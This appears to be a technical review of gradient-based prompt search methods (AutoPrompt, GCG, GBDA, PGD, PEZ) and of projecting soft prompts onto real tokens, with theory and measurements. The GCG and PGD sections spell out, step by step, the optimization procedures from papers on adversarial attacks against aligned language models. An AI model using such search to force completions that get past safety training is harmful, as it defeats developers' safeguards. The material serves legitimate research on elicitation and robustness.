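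*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) combined the estimate with exact measurement. At each step, it picks one position, shortlists the k tokens with the best estimates, runs the model with each in place, and keeps the best. Shin and colleagues used shortlists of 10 to 100 tokens to find prompts that reveal what a model has already learned. For example, adding "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after film reviews let the language model RoBERTa classify them as positive or negative with 91% accuracy. They used one batch of examples to make the shortlist and another to measure the candidates, which helps avoid prompts that suit only a few examples. Forcing a completion involves only one target string, so it can't be split into batches this way.

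Searching one position at a time can repeat work. In the version that *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes, the program picks a position at random and accepts only candidates that lower the loss. Su and colleagues give the example of a two-token prompt. If no candidate helps at one position, the next step still has a 50% chance of picking that position and repeating the same measurements. Once no candidate helps at either position, the search repeats the same measurements forever.

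*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which considers all positions at once. With the paper's settings and a 20-token prompt, each step works as follows.

1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient at every position.
2. Shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates at each position, for a pool of 5,120 possible swaps.
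3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the pool. Each one gives a new prompt that differs from the current prompt at one position.
4. Run the model on all 512 prompts and measure their exact losses.
5. Move to the prompt with the lowest loss.

They ran 500 such steps. The order within each shortlist has no effect, because all 256 tokens are equally likely to be drawn. Any particular swap, including the top-ranked one, has only about a 10% chance of being among the 512 drawn. GCG thus uses the gradient as a coarse filter, which is about as far as the measurements by Cardoso and colleagues would justify relying on it.

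Zou and colleagues call the difference between GCG and AutoPrompt "seemingly minor", but they found that GCG did much better with the same number of forward passes per step. Their settings may explain part of this gap. They gave AutoPrompt the same shortlist size of 256 and the same batch size of 512 as GCG. If their AutoPrompt runs drew each batch from one position's shortlist, at least half of the candidates evaluated were repeats.

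Su and colleagues' method pools positions without random drawing. It measures the top five tokens at each of 30 positions, 150 candidates in all. If none lowers the loss, it moves on to the next five at each position, so it doesn't repeat failed measurements.

As printed, GCG's algorithm always moves to the best of the 512 candidate prompts, even if the current prompt is better. The loss can therefore rise. This may help the search escape a prompt that no sampled swap improves, but an implementation needs to save the best prompt found so far. The version in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) keeps the current prompt when no candidate improves on it, and stops early.

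The search can get stuck in local minima even with exact measurement. If "New York" is a better pair than "San Francisco", for example, changing one token at a time means passing through "New Francisco" or "San York", either of which could be worse than both. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from identical starting prompts and found that the results varied a lot, with a median spread in final activation of 20% of the highest activation in their reference data. It is therefore worth running the search several times, even from the same starting point.

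### Blending tokens with GBDA

The HotFlip estimate is inaccurate for a swap because a swap is a large jump, but it is much more accurate for a small move. In the "good night" example, a blend of 90% "table" and 10% "stars" has a loss of 2.13, an improvement of 0.87, which is close to the estimated 1.0. Methods that use relaxed token weights therefore move gradually and recompute the gradient along the way.

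Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced one such method, GBDA. It stores a table of scores Θ with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary token. A softmax over each row gives a weight π_v for every token v, and the model can receive the blended embedding

e = Σ_v π_v E_v

If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, this is simply that token's embedding.

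GBDA treats the weights as probabilities. It aims for a distribution from which randomly drawn hard prompts tend to have a low loss. Drawing a token is an abrupt choice with no useful gradient, so GBDA replaces it with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax:

weight of v = exp((Θ_v + G_v)/T) / Σ_u exp((Θ_u + G_u)/T)

Here each G is a fresh random draw from the Gumbel distribution, and T is a temperature. With Gumbel noise, each token's chance of having the highest noisy score equals its softmax probability. When T is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest noisy score. A higher T gives more even blends, which are smoother to optimize but less like real text.

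Guo and colleagues ran the Adam optimizer for 100 steps, with a learning rate of 0.3 and 10 noisy samples per step. Their task was to find small edits that change a classifier's answer, such as replacing "camel" with "animal". After optimization, they sampled real tokens and tested the resulting text. Samples can fail even when the relaxed loss is low, so they drew up to 100 and stopped at the first success. Before testing each sample, they converted it to text and tokenized it again. This changed about 2% of tokens; for example, "jui" and "cy" became "juic" and "y". When Jones and colleagues used GBDA as a baseline, they took the most probable token at each position instead of sampling.

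Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, criticize this approach because Gumbel-softmax makes each noisy sample look almost like a single token but doesn't make the underlying probabilities concentrate on one. Because GBDA draws each position independently, an even split between "New York" and "San Francisco" would make half of its samples "New Francisco" or "San York". Even if all 20 positions gave the right token a probability of 90%, only about 12% of samples would have every token right.

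### Projection onto the simplex

Geisler and colleagues use a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that updates the token weights directly, without the random noise. The weights at each position must be at least zero and add up to 1. The set of all such weights is called the probability simplex. With three tokens, it is a triangle with one token at each corner and blends everywhere else.

A gradient step usually moves the weights outside the simplex. Suppose it gives "table" a weight of 0.85, "stars" 0.45 and "lamp" 0.05, with zero for everything else. These add up to 1.35 instead of 1. Simplex projection finds the closest valid weights by subtracting the same amount from each and replacing negative results with zero. Subtracting 0.15 here leaves 0.70 for "table", 0.30 for "stars" and nothing for "lamp". The projection tends to reduce small weights to zero, whereas a softmax gives every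 token some weight. On one prompt for Falcon, an open model with about 65,000 tokens, PGD narrowed the choice to about 10 tokens per position.

The next operation limits how evenly the remaining weights are spread. Geisler and colleagues measure this with the Gini index:

Gini index = 1 − Σ_v π_v²

The score is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even blend of two. The 70/30 blend scores 0.42. If the limit is 0.32, entropy projection moves the weights away from 50/50 until they reach 80/20, which scores 0.32. With more tokens, this move can make some weights negative, so the method repeats the simplex projection. The result may then miss the limit after one pass, but repeated steps eventually reach it.

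(Anyone implementing this from the paper should check the pseudocode for entropy projection, because its inequality looks reversed. As printed, it leaves evenly spread weights alone and spreads out concentrated ones, contrary to the stated aim.)

PGD then picks the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting hard prompt and saves the prompt if its loss is the lowest so far. If it goes too long without an improvement, it restarts from the best prompt. It can also give each position a strength between 0 and 1 in the model's attention layers, which lets it gradually add or remove tokens and so change the prompt's length.

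The entropy limit seems to matter less than the basic choice of relaxation. On Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Geisler and colleagues report a mean loss of 0.092 with simplex projection alone and 0.085 when variable length was added. Adding the entropy limit as well lowered the loss to 0.078, but the standard errors were around 0.01, so that last improvement could be due to chance.

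SODA, the method in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), also optimizes relaxed token weights, with decay and periodic resets.

### Why a good blend can round to a bad token

"Projection" means different things in PEZ and PGD. PEZ takes a vector of d numbers and returns the nearest token embedding, so the result is always a real token. PGD's simplex projection takes one number per vocabulary token and returns the nearest valid set of weights, which usually still blends several tokens. PGD gets real tokens in a separate step, by choosing the token with the largest weight at each position.

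That rounding step is also a kind of nearest-point projection, because the corner of the simplex closest to any blend represents the token with the largest weight. But all corners are equally far apart, so distances in the simplex don't show which tokens have similar embeddings. Rounding the weights and projecting the blended embedding can therefore give different tokens.

The "good night" example shows how much this can matter. The blend of 70% "table" and 30% "stars" has the embedding

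0.7 × (0, 0) + 0.3 × (3, 2) = (0.9, 0.6)

The blend happens to equal the embedding of "sleep", so its loss is 1.17. Rounding to the largest weight gives "table", with a loss of 3. Nearest-token projection gives "sleep" and leaves the loss unchanged, because the model's output is the same for the blend and for "sleep".

An exact coincidence like this is easy to arrange with two numbers per embedding and much less likely with thousands, but the underlying problem does not depend on it. A blend of 62% "table" and 38% "stars" has a loss of about 1.08, lower than any of the five real tokens. If the optimizer were choosing randomly between hard prompts, the average loss could never be lower than that of the best one. A blend can have a lower loss than all of them because the model processes a vector that is not the embedding of any of the five tokens.

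Limiting the entropy makes such blends less effective. At 80/20, the blend's loss rises to 1.52, which is worse than choosing "sleep" alone, so an optimizer under this limit can reach a lower loss by shifting its weight to "sleep" before rounding. However, Geisler and colleagues report that many steps can pass before PGD finds a better hard prompt, and they conclude that effective hard prompts appear to be much harder to find than relaxed ones.

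PEZ avoids this rounding problem because it runs the model only on real tokens.

### Cost per step

The table counts model runs per step for one prompt, using the settings described above. Only the gradient requires backward passes.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | What one step can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 1 | 1 | Any number of tokens, or none |
| AutoPrompt | 11 to 101 | 1 | One token |
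| GCG | 513 | 1 | One token |
| GBDA | 10 | 10 | All the token weights |
| PGD | 2 | 1 | All the token weights |

PGD's second forward pass evaluates the rounded prompt. Ranking the vocabulary adds little computation to AutoPrompt or GCG. Shin and colleagues note that ranking it for one position takes as many multiplications as the model's final layer uses to score the next token. Zou and colleagues write that the forward passes for candidates are "by far the dominant computation" in GCG.

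A backward pass typically takes about as much compute as two forward passes. By that estimate, a PEZ step uses the equivalent of 3 forward passes and a GCG step about 515, roughly 170 times as much. The gap is smaller if PEZ optimizes several prompts in parallel. Zou and colleagues ran PEZ with 16 random starts, which cuts the ratio to about 11.

Geisler and colleagues timed three of the methods on Vicuna with a single A100 GPU. GCG ran at 0.3 steps per second, even with its batch reduced to 256 to fit in memory. GBDA ran at 29.3 and PGD at 28.2, though the PGD figure comes from running 25 prompts in parallel and dividing the time among them.

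These ratios don't show which method reaches a good prompt with the least computation, because a GCG step evaluates 512 prompts and a PEZ step evaluates one. The computation required also affected which methods researchers compared. To avoid AutoPrompt's extra forward passes, Wen and colleagues first tried it with a shortlist of one token. AutoPrompt-SGD did better, so they used that as the baseline for PEZ. PEZ's advantage over "AutoPrompt" is therefore an advantage over another projection method, not over coordinate search.

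## Theory: what nearest-token projection preserves

Nearest-token projection guarantees only that no other token's embedding is closer to the original vector. A projected prompt will work as well as the original only if prompts that are close together in embedding space have similar losses, and often they don't.

### Distance and loss

A standard inequality, which Bai and colleagues use in their proofs, connects the two. Call a loss β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Then for any two prompts Z and Y,

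L(Y) ≤ L(Z) + ∇L(Z)·(Y − Z) + (β/2)‖Y − Z‖²

At a fully optimized soft prompt the gradient is zero, so the middle term vanishes and

projection gap ≤ (β/2)‖Proj(Z) − Z‖²

A short projection distance therefore limits the increase in loss only if β, which measures how sharply the loss can curve, is also small. Nothing in soft prompt training keeps β small.

People who round network weights rely on the same reasoning. Dockhorn, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying and Generalizing BinaryConnect*, expect a nearby rounded network to perform about as well as the original if the loss is "reasonably smooth". Bai and colleagues found some support for this on an image classifier. They started from three trained networks and produced binary networks with two methods. ProxQuant changed the signs of about 28% of the weights, while BinaryConnect changed about 37% and ended with a higher error rate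 from all three starting points. Bai and colleagues conclude that there was a good binary network near each starting point. Rounding the starting weights directly would have changed no signs, so the good network was not the nearest one.

### Three positions rounded separately

Suppose a prompt has three positions, each token's embedding is either 0 or 1, and the loss is (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ − 1)². Soft prompt training from (0, 0, 0) ends at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has zero loss. Each position is closer to 0 than to 1, so projection gives (0, 0, 0), which has a loss of 1.

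| Hard prompt | Distance from the soft prompt | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.82 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.15 | 4 |

A perfect hard prompt, (1, 0, 0), is one swap away from the projection. The projection gap is 1, but the soft-hard performance gap is zero.

Projection fails here because it rounds each position without regard to the others. Each rounding error is only 1/3, but all three go in the same direction and the loss depends on their sum. With 100 positions and the same target sum, the soft prompt has 0.01 everywhere. Projection moves it a Euclidean distance of only 0.1, yet the loss still rises from 0 to 1. The nearest hard prompt with zero loss is almost ten times as far from the soft prompt.

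The loss from projection can also be much larger. With 20 positions and a target sum of 9, every position of the soft prompt is 0.45, and projection sets them all to zero, which gives a loss of 81. Coordinate search could remove this loss in nine swaps, each of which lowers it.

Another remedy is to round one position at a time and re-optimize the rest. Fixing the first position in the three-token example at 0 moves the other two to 1/2 each. However the second is then rounded, the third can move to the value that returns the loss to zero. Tokens in a real prompt also depend on each other, as "New" and "York" do.

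### One cell per token

Projection divides embedding space into cells, one for each token. Under Euclidean distance, the cells form a Voronoi diagram, in which the border between two neighbouring cells is the flat surface halfway between their token embeddings. Projection likewise divides the space of soft prompts with m positions into one cell for each possible hard prompt of that length. Soft prompts in the same cell have the same projection however far apart they are, but even a small change to a soft prompt changes its projection if it crosses a border.

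In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) prove two propositions about this many-to-one mapping. Proposition 1 is that nearest-neighbour projection, under any metric, maps infinitely many vectors to every token. To prove it, they draw a ball around token v's embedding whose radius is half the distance to the nearest other embedding. By the triangle inequality, every vector in the ball is closer to v than to any other token, so all of them project to v.

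"Any metric" is slightly too broad. A metric that sets the distance between any two different points to 1 meets the formal definition, but the ball then contains only the embedding itself. The proof works for Euclidean distance, provided no two tokens share an embedding.

Results that assume a metric don't cover the dot product, which Khashabi and colleagues use to define their projection. With one-dimensional token embeddings at 0, 1 and 3, every positive vector has its highest dot product with 3 and every negative vector with 0, so the token at 1 can be selected only at zero, where all three tie. Cosine similarity is not a metric either, but it ignores length, so all positive multiples of a vector project to the same token.

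According to Proposition 2, a projection drawn uniformly at random from all functions from vectors to tokens will, with probability 1, send infinitely many vectors to every token. With a vocabulary of two tokens, choosing a function means choosing which set of vectors maps to the first token, and the proof relies on the chance of choosing a finite set being zero. The proof is loose because it leaves "uniformly" undefined and treats sets with equally many members as equally probable. The conclusion is correct if "uniformly" means a separate fair coin toss for each vector. But a function chosen this way doesn't depend on distance, so the result has little bearing on nearest-token projection.

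### The Prompt Waywardness hypothesis

Khashabi and colleagues go further and propose that a soft prompt can work well while projecting to any text whatsoever. In the notation used here, their hypothesis is that for every prompt length m, model and dataset there is a small Δ such that, for any hard prompt x of length m, some soft prompt Z satisfies

|L(Z) − L(Z\*)| < Δ and Proj(Z) = x

Z\* is the soft prompt that minimizes the training loss, and both losses in the formula are measured on test data. The text x can be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it.

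If every cell contains a soft prompt with a finite loss, the hypothesis always holds for some large enough Δ, because there are finitely many hard prompts of length m. It is therefore informative only if Δ is small. Experiments are needed to find how small Δ can be, and on five classification tasks, Khashabi and colleagues typically lost about 2% of accuracy or less.

The two propositions don't prove the hypothesis, because they don't involve a model or a loss. If a model's first operation replaced every input vector with the nearest token embedding, infinitely many soft prompts would still share each projection. But prompts with the same projection would behave identically, so a good soft prompt could never project to a bad hard one.

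Khashabi and colleagues suggest that real models are different because of their depth. Soft prompts enter before the first layer, and deeper networks can compute more complicated functions of their inputs, so even a narrow cell might contain prompts for many different tasks. They offer this as a plausible intuition, not a theorem. However, results about expressive power mostly concern what a network could compute with suitable weights, while a prompt optimizer has to work with one frozen model.

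If the hypothesis is true, a soft prompt's low loss is almost useless for predicting the loss after projection, because the projection could be any hard prompt, from the best to the worst. Pulling the vectors toward tokens with a distance penalty doesn't solve this, since there may be good soft prompts close to useless text. Khashabi and colleagues see the same problem with methods that reward a soft prompt for doing the task and separately reward its projection for being readable, which could produce fluent text unrelated to the task. They expect similar difficulty in finding a meaningful input that makes a model answer "Joe Biden", a task close to the forced-completion problem.

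PEZ avoids this problem by running the model only on real tokens, but it has difficulty moving from one set of tokens to a better one.

### Gradient bias in PEZ

In ordinary gradient descent, the next prompt is Z − ηg, where g is the gradient at Z. Substituting this into the inequality above gives

L(Z − ηg) ≤ L(Z) − η‖g‖² + (β/2)η²‖g‖²

When η is small enough, the improvement in the second term outweighs the possible harm in the third. A small step is therefore safe.

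PEZ has no equivalent safe step, because its projected prompt either stays the same or jumps to at least one new token, and the jump is at least as long as the distance between two token embeddings. Lowering η delays the jump without shortening it. At the new token, the slope may be reversed. More steps would average out random noise but not this error, because PEZ repeats it whenever it returns to the same token. Many of the gradients that push a vector over a border may also come from earlier prompts with different tokens in the other positions.

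In the three-position example, the gradient at (0, 0, 0) is −2 at every position, so PEZ raises all three values together, although raising any one of them to 1 would solve the problem. With a step size of 0.1, the background values go from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the projection changes to (1, 1, 1). The loss there is 4 and the gradient is +4 at every position, so the values fall back to 0.2. PEZ then repeats a cycle of two steps at (0, 0, 0) and one at (1, 1, 1).

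Wen and colleagues' Algorithm 1 never checks whether the new tokens have a lower loss than the old ones. Saving the best prompt seen, as their released code does, wouldn't help in this case because the run never visits a prompt with zero loss. A run that starts at (1, 1, 0) also fails, alternating between that prompt and (0, 0, 0). PEZ with plain gradient steps succeeds from only three of the eight possible hard prompts, and those three already have zero loss. Coordinate search succeeds from all eight in at most two swaps.

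This failure requires perfect symmetry between positions. If the background values started at (0.35, 0, 0), one step would take them to (0.55, 0.2, 0.2), which projects to (1, 0, 0). Positions in a language model usually receive different gradients, so PEZ is unlikely to get stuck in exactly this way. But the example shows that PEZ can miss a solution one swap away, even when the loss is smooth and convex.

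### What guarantees exist

Most of the theory of straight-through updates comes from networks with rounded weights. Li and colleagues prove that BinaryConnect approaches the minimum of a convex loss (one with no separate valleys), up to an error floor. They assume bounded gradients, a bounded region of possible weights and a step size that shrinks as 1/√t. The floor is

√n · δ · K · D

where n is the number of weights, δ the spacing between permitted values, K the smoothness constant (β above) and D the width of the region. Bai and colleagues point out that for weights of −1 and +1, the floor is so high that the bound is useless. Token embeddings don't form a regular grid, but they too are far apart compared with gradient steps, and a language model's loss is not convex.

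Li and colleagues state that the floor disappears for quadratic losses, whether the method uses stochastic rounding or rounds to the nearest value. The claim can't be right for rounding to the nearest value. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 0.3)² and the permitted values are whole numbers. A background weight below 0.5 rounds to 0, where the gradient pushes it up, and one above 0.5 rounds to 1, where the gradient pushes it down, so the weight settles at 0.5 instead of 0.3. The claim is plausible for stochastic rounding, whose errors average to zero, but PEZ always rounds to the nearest token.

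These guarantees also apply only to an average of the unrounded weights over the run, not to the rounded weights that the network would use. Averages are even less useful for text. In the three-position example, PEZ is at (0, 0, 0) for two-thirds of the run and at (1, 1, 1) for one-third, so its hard prompts average to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This average is a perfect soft prompt, but no hard prompt in the run has a loss below 1.

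Changing the update can give stronger guarantees. Bai and colleagues prove that ProxQuant approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, if both the loss and the penalty for leaving the permitted values are smooth. PEZ instead computes gradients at the projected point and applies them to the unprojected one. Bai and colleagues construct a smooth one-dimensional problem on which this kind of update oscillates forever between two non-stationary points. However, ProxQuant's guarantee doesn't ensure that the result is a good token, or a token at all, because it only covers stationary points of the loss plus the penalty.

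Dockhorn and colleagues keep BinaryConnect's update but soften the projection. Applied to prompts, one version would move each vector only part of the way to its nearest token, using ProxQuant's formula, and compute the gradient at that point. They prove convergence results for their general method and report that it outperformed both BinaryConnect and ProxQuant on a standard image-classification dataset.

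Other guarantees depend on averaging over data. In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) study networks that round their internal signals instead of their weights. They prove that a well-chosen straight-through gradient points, on average, in a direction that lowers the loss over the data distribution. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) notes that earlier analysis found the identity version, which treats the derivative of rounding as 1, unstable near certain local minima. PEZ uses the identity version, but for prompt vectors instead of internal signals.

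*Beyond Discreteness* (2025) proves a result about the rounded weights of a two-layer binary network with normally distributed random inputs. With n-dimensional data, on the order of n² samples are enough for the average over the run to converge to the best weights, and on the order of n⁴ for the last iterate. If the labels are noisy, the weights repeatedly reach the exact optimum and then leave it, which is another reason to save the best result of a run. In the paper's experiments, the guarantees did not hold for some other input distributions. None of these averaging arguments applies to a forced completion, because it has a single target and a fixed transformer.

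### Whether a suitable hard prompt exists

Several theorems in the September 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues concern whether a suitable prompt exists. Besides the result for greedy decoding, they prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt of bounded length brings the loss below a given threshold, even for a single target, although a proposed prompt is easy to check. The proof uses a logic puzzle in which a token's presence means that a variable is true. Whether the prompt works depends on the combination of tokens, so it can't be decided one position at a time.

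The counting argument applies to losses as well as exact matches. The probabilities of all possible targets after a prompt sum to at most 1, so at most e^α targets of a given length can have a loss of α or less. For α = 5, the limit is 148 targets per prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000, 20-token prompts can therefore reach a loss of 5 or less on at most 0.3% of all 21-token strings. In theory, this limit does not apply to soft prompts, because each vector can take infinitely many values.

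According to another theorem, if a prompt's length is fixed at, say, 20 tokens, or grows more slowly than the target's length (for example, in proportion to its square root), the prompt hardly changes the average loss per token once the target is long enough. This is because attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, spreads over more and more target tokens, leaving the prompt with a shrinking share. The theorem doesn't specify how long the target must be in practice, and it doesn't rule out a short prompt making the model produce a long passage that it already predicts well once the passage has started.

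Two of the paper's limits don't apply to forced completions, which have one target and need no separate query. Yu and colleagues prove that for certain sets of queries, no transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers by prompts whose length is bounded by a polynomial in the answer length. The proof uses two queries that share a prompt but need different final tokens. They also show that a very long prompt can outweigh the query so much that different queries get the same answer.

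Yu and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of queries in which none is the beginning of another, some transformer can be prompted to give any answers up to a chosen length. However, they construct that transformer for those specific queries. The theorems don't establish whether an existing model can be prompted to produce a particular phrase, though finding a prompt that works would show that it can.

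## Measurements of soft prompts before and after projection

Measuring a projection gap requires running the model twice, once with a trained soft prompt and once with its nearest tokens. Very few researchers have published both results. Most who project a soft prompt only read the tokens to see whether they describe the task. The most direct comparison, from 2026, uses object detection scores rather than the token-forcing loss.

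Khashabi and colleagues showed that a soft prompt can work well while projecting to irrelevant text. They never ran the projected text as a prompt, so they didn't compare performance before and after projection. Wen and colleagues and Shi and colleagues nonetheless both cite them as showing that projection significantly lowers performance.

### Good soft prompts next to irrelevant text

Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and 62 target texts that had nothing to do with the tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. For each text and each of five classification datasets, they trained a soft prompt of the same length as the text to minimize

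L(Z) + γ · (1/m) Σ_j ‖z_j − E_{x_j}‖²

Here L is the classification loss and x_j is the j-th token of the target text. The second term pulls each vector toward its target token. With γ = 0.01 the pull is weak, since moving every vector a distance of 1 from its target adds only 0.01 to the total loss. Training started at the target text's embeddings and ran for 2,000 steps. The comparison prompts had the same length and starting point but were trained without the second term.

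They then projected each vector to the token with the highest dot product and measured the word overlap between these tokens and the target text as an F1 score, which penalizes missing and extra words.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
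| AGNews | News topics, 4 classes | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj | Subjective or objective, 2 classes | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC | Question types, 6 classes | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The relative loss of accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 2.3%. One soft prompt classified news stories with 89.2% accuracy, though its projection matched word for word an instruction about drawing a conclusion from two facts. Another projected to a line of code and rated film reviews about as well as an unconstrained prompt.

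Pulling the prompts toward a correct description of the task lowered accuracy by about 1.5% on average, roughly as much as pulling them toward irrelevant text. Each task had five hand-written descriptions.

Longer prompts and larger models made the mismatch worse. With four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%, but with 14 or more it was nearly complete and accuracy dropped only slightly, probably because the effect can be spread over many vectors, so each needs to move only a little. On SST-2, the loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% with the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

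These experiments show that good soft prompts exist close to many irrelevant texts, but not that ordinary training ends up near irrelevant text, because every search began at the chosen text and the penalty kept it close. When a few words changed, some of the new ones suited the task. In one SST-5 prompt, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 51.2% for a prompt that projected to the original sentence.

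### What the nearest tokens show

When training doesn't pull a soft prompt toward chosen text, its nearest tokens can hint at its purpose. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) lists the five nearest tokens, by cosine similarity, to vectors trained for Google's T5 models. These tokens formed tight groups, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the tokens nearest to random vectors did not. When the vectors were trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature or science, words like "science" and "engineering" came up often. However, the tokens made little sense when read in sequence.

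The same paper reports that vectors which started as the names of the answer classes often still had those names among their nearest neighbours after training. That could mean the names were useful, or only that the vectors had started there. (Class names also turned up after random starts, so the starting point can't be the whole explanation.)

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, found a much stronger effect of the starting point. They trained soft prompts of 256 vectors, initialized as token embeddings, to make a "student" model imitate a "teacher", a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning. In each of six models, 84–100% of the vectors still had their starting token as nearest neighbour at the end. But in five of the models the vectors had moved far from their starting tokens, with a median cosine similarity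 to them of only 0.25–0.34.

A soft prompt vector can move far from its starting token and still project back to it. Suppose the vector starts at a token embedding of length 1, and training adds a movement of length 3 at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity to the starting token falls from 1 to 1/√10, about 0.32. If another token of length 1 had a similarity of 0.2 to the start and is also at right angles to the movement, its similarity falls by the same factor, to 0.06. The starting token is also closer by Euclidean distance. Another token can become the closest only if the movement points toward it, and in a space with thousands of dimensions most directions point toward no token in particular. Projection therefore returns the starting token and discards the movement, which is everything the optimizer learned.

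For one of the six models, we can estimate how much of the soft prompt's benefit projection would remove. The student was a version of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, and its soft prompt was for mathematics. Training hardly changed the direction of the prompt's vectors, which had a median cosine similarity of 0.999 to their starting tokens, so nearly all of them should project back to those tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the student's next-token probabilities differed from the teacher's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.225 with no soft prompt and 0.030 with the trained one. The starting tokens closed only 2% of the difference between student and teacher, which implies a divergence of about 0.22.

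Projection would thus undo almost all of the training. The implied projection gap is about 0.19 per token, if the loss is the average against the teacher's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues did not run the projected prompt, so this is an inference from their figures. They did test three written instructions, including one to question and check each intermediate result, and none closed more than 2.1% of the difference. But they tested only these three and did not search for better ones, so the result is weak evidence about the best possible hard prompt.

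The GPT-OSS result is also a reason to be cautious about using distance to measure how well text represents a soft prompt. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) proposes such measures under the name "faithfulness". A distance of zero means a projection gap of zero, but a cosine of 0.999 (an angle of about 2.6 degrees) evidently does not guarantee a small one.

Some soft prompts are not close to any token. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) trained a single linear layer, called an adapter, to turn the output of a speech recognition model into soft prompt vectors, one for each short slice of audio. The language model stayed frozen, and with the best adapter it got 2.98% of words wrong on clear recordings. The median cosine similarity between a speech vector and its nearest token was 0.11–0.14, compared with 0.55–0.63 for real tokens held out from the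 comparison set.

These speech vectors are barely closer to token embeddings than random vectors are. In Gemma 2 2B, the nearest of about 164,000 token embeddings had a median similarity of 0.12–0.135 to a speech vector. If the embeddings pointed in independent random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions, an arbitrary vector's nearest token would have a similarity of about 0.09. Real embeddings are not independent, so the comparison is rough. Kielian and colleagues also looked up the ten nearest neighbours of 12,000 speech vectors, among both tokens and other speech vectors. Only two of the 12,000 had a token among their ten. Replacing such vectors with their nearest tokens seems very unlikely to work, though the researchers did not try it.

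Moving the vectors closer to tokens did not help either. Kielian and colleagues fitted a linear map to vocabulary tokens and used it to carry the speech vectors into a second language model. One version of the map gave nearest-token similarities of 0.42–0.63, about the same as for real tokens, but the second model still got at least half the words wrong in every recording.

### Scores after projection

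In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple tested projected prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. The task was to find objects in specialized pictures such as aerial photographs. For each dataset, they trained one to three soft prompt vectors on ten labelled images, starting each vector as the embedding of a single space character. After training, they replaced each vector with the text token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it, and tested the model again without retraining.

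The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds the right objects and draws accurate boxes around them. The text naming the objects was present in every case.

| Dataset | No soft prompt | Trained soft prompt | Nearest text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| aerial-airport | 4.4 | 11.4 | 6.9 |
| actions | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| all-elements | 10.6 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
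| defect-detection | 4.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| flir-camera-objects | 9.3 | 16.6 | 11.3 |
| lacrosse | 14.2 | 24.0 | 17.6 |
| new-defects-in-wood | 5.9 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| wb-prova | 27.6 | 28.8 | 25.1 |

(On a ninth dataset, of dental images, every version scored zero.)

Projection lowered the score on all eight datasets, but the projected prompts still did better than no soft prompt on six of them. The researchers calculate that, on those six, the projected prompts kept about 33% of the gain from training. The figure falls to 24% when the other two datasets are included. The researchers advise treating differences of less than one point as ties because results varied a lot between training runs. By that standard, the projected prompts did better than no soft prompt on four datasets, worse on one and tied on three.

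Even this modest success may have little to do with what the vectors learned. The researchers report that the closest text token is "usually the initialized (space) token". Where that holds, the projected prompt is one, two or three spaces inserted next to the image. A fairer baseline would put untrained spaces in the same position, but the comparison doesn't include one. The researchers chose spaces because they expected them to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If they were right, projecting onto spaces would restore the baseline score. The scores differ from the baseline by up to 3.4 points, so either many of the nearest tokens were something else, or spaces do affect detection.

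In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained four soft prompts of ten vectors each on Qwen3-VL-2B, a smaller model in the same family. When the model was given a list of numbers with no instructions, two of the prompts made it add the numbers and two made it multiply them. On 100 new lists per task, the model's answers were exactly right 86–100% of the time. At all 40 positions across the four prompts, the nearest token was the same rare musical symbol, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Projecting each vector onto its nearest token would therefore make the four prompts identical and lose the difference between adding and multiplying, although the researchers did not run the projected prompts.

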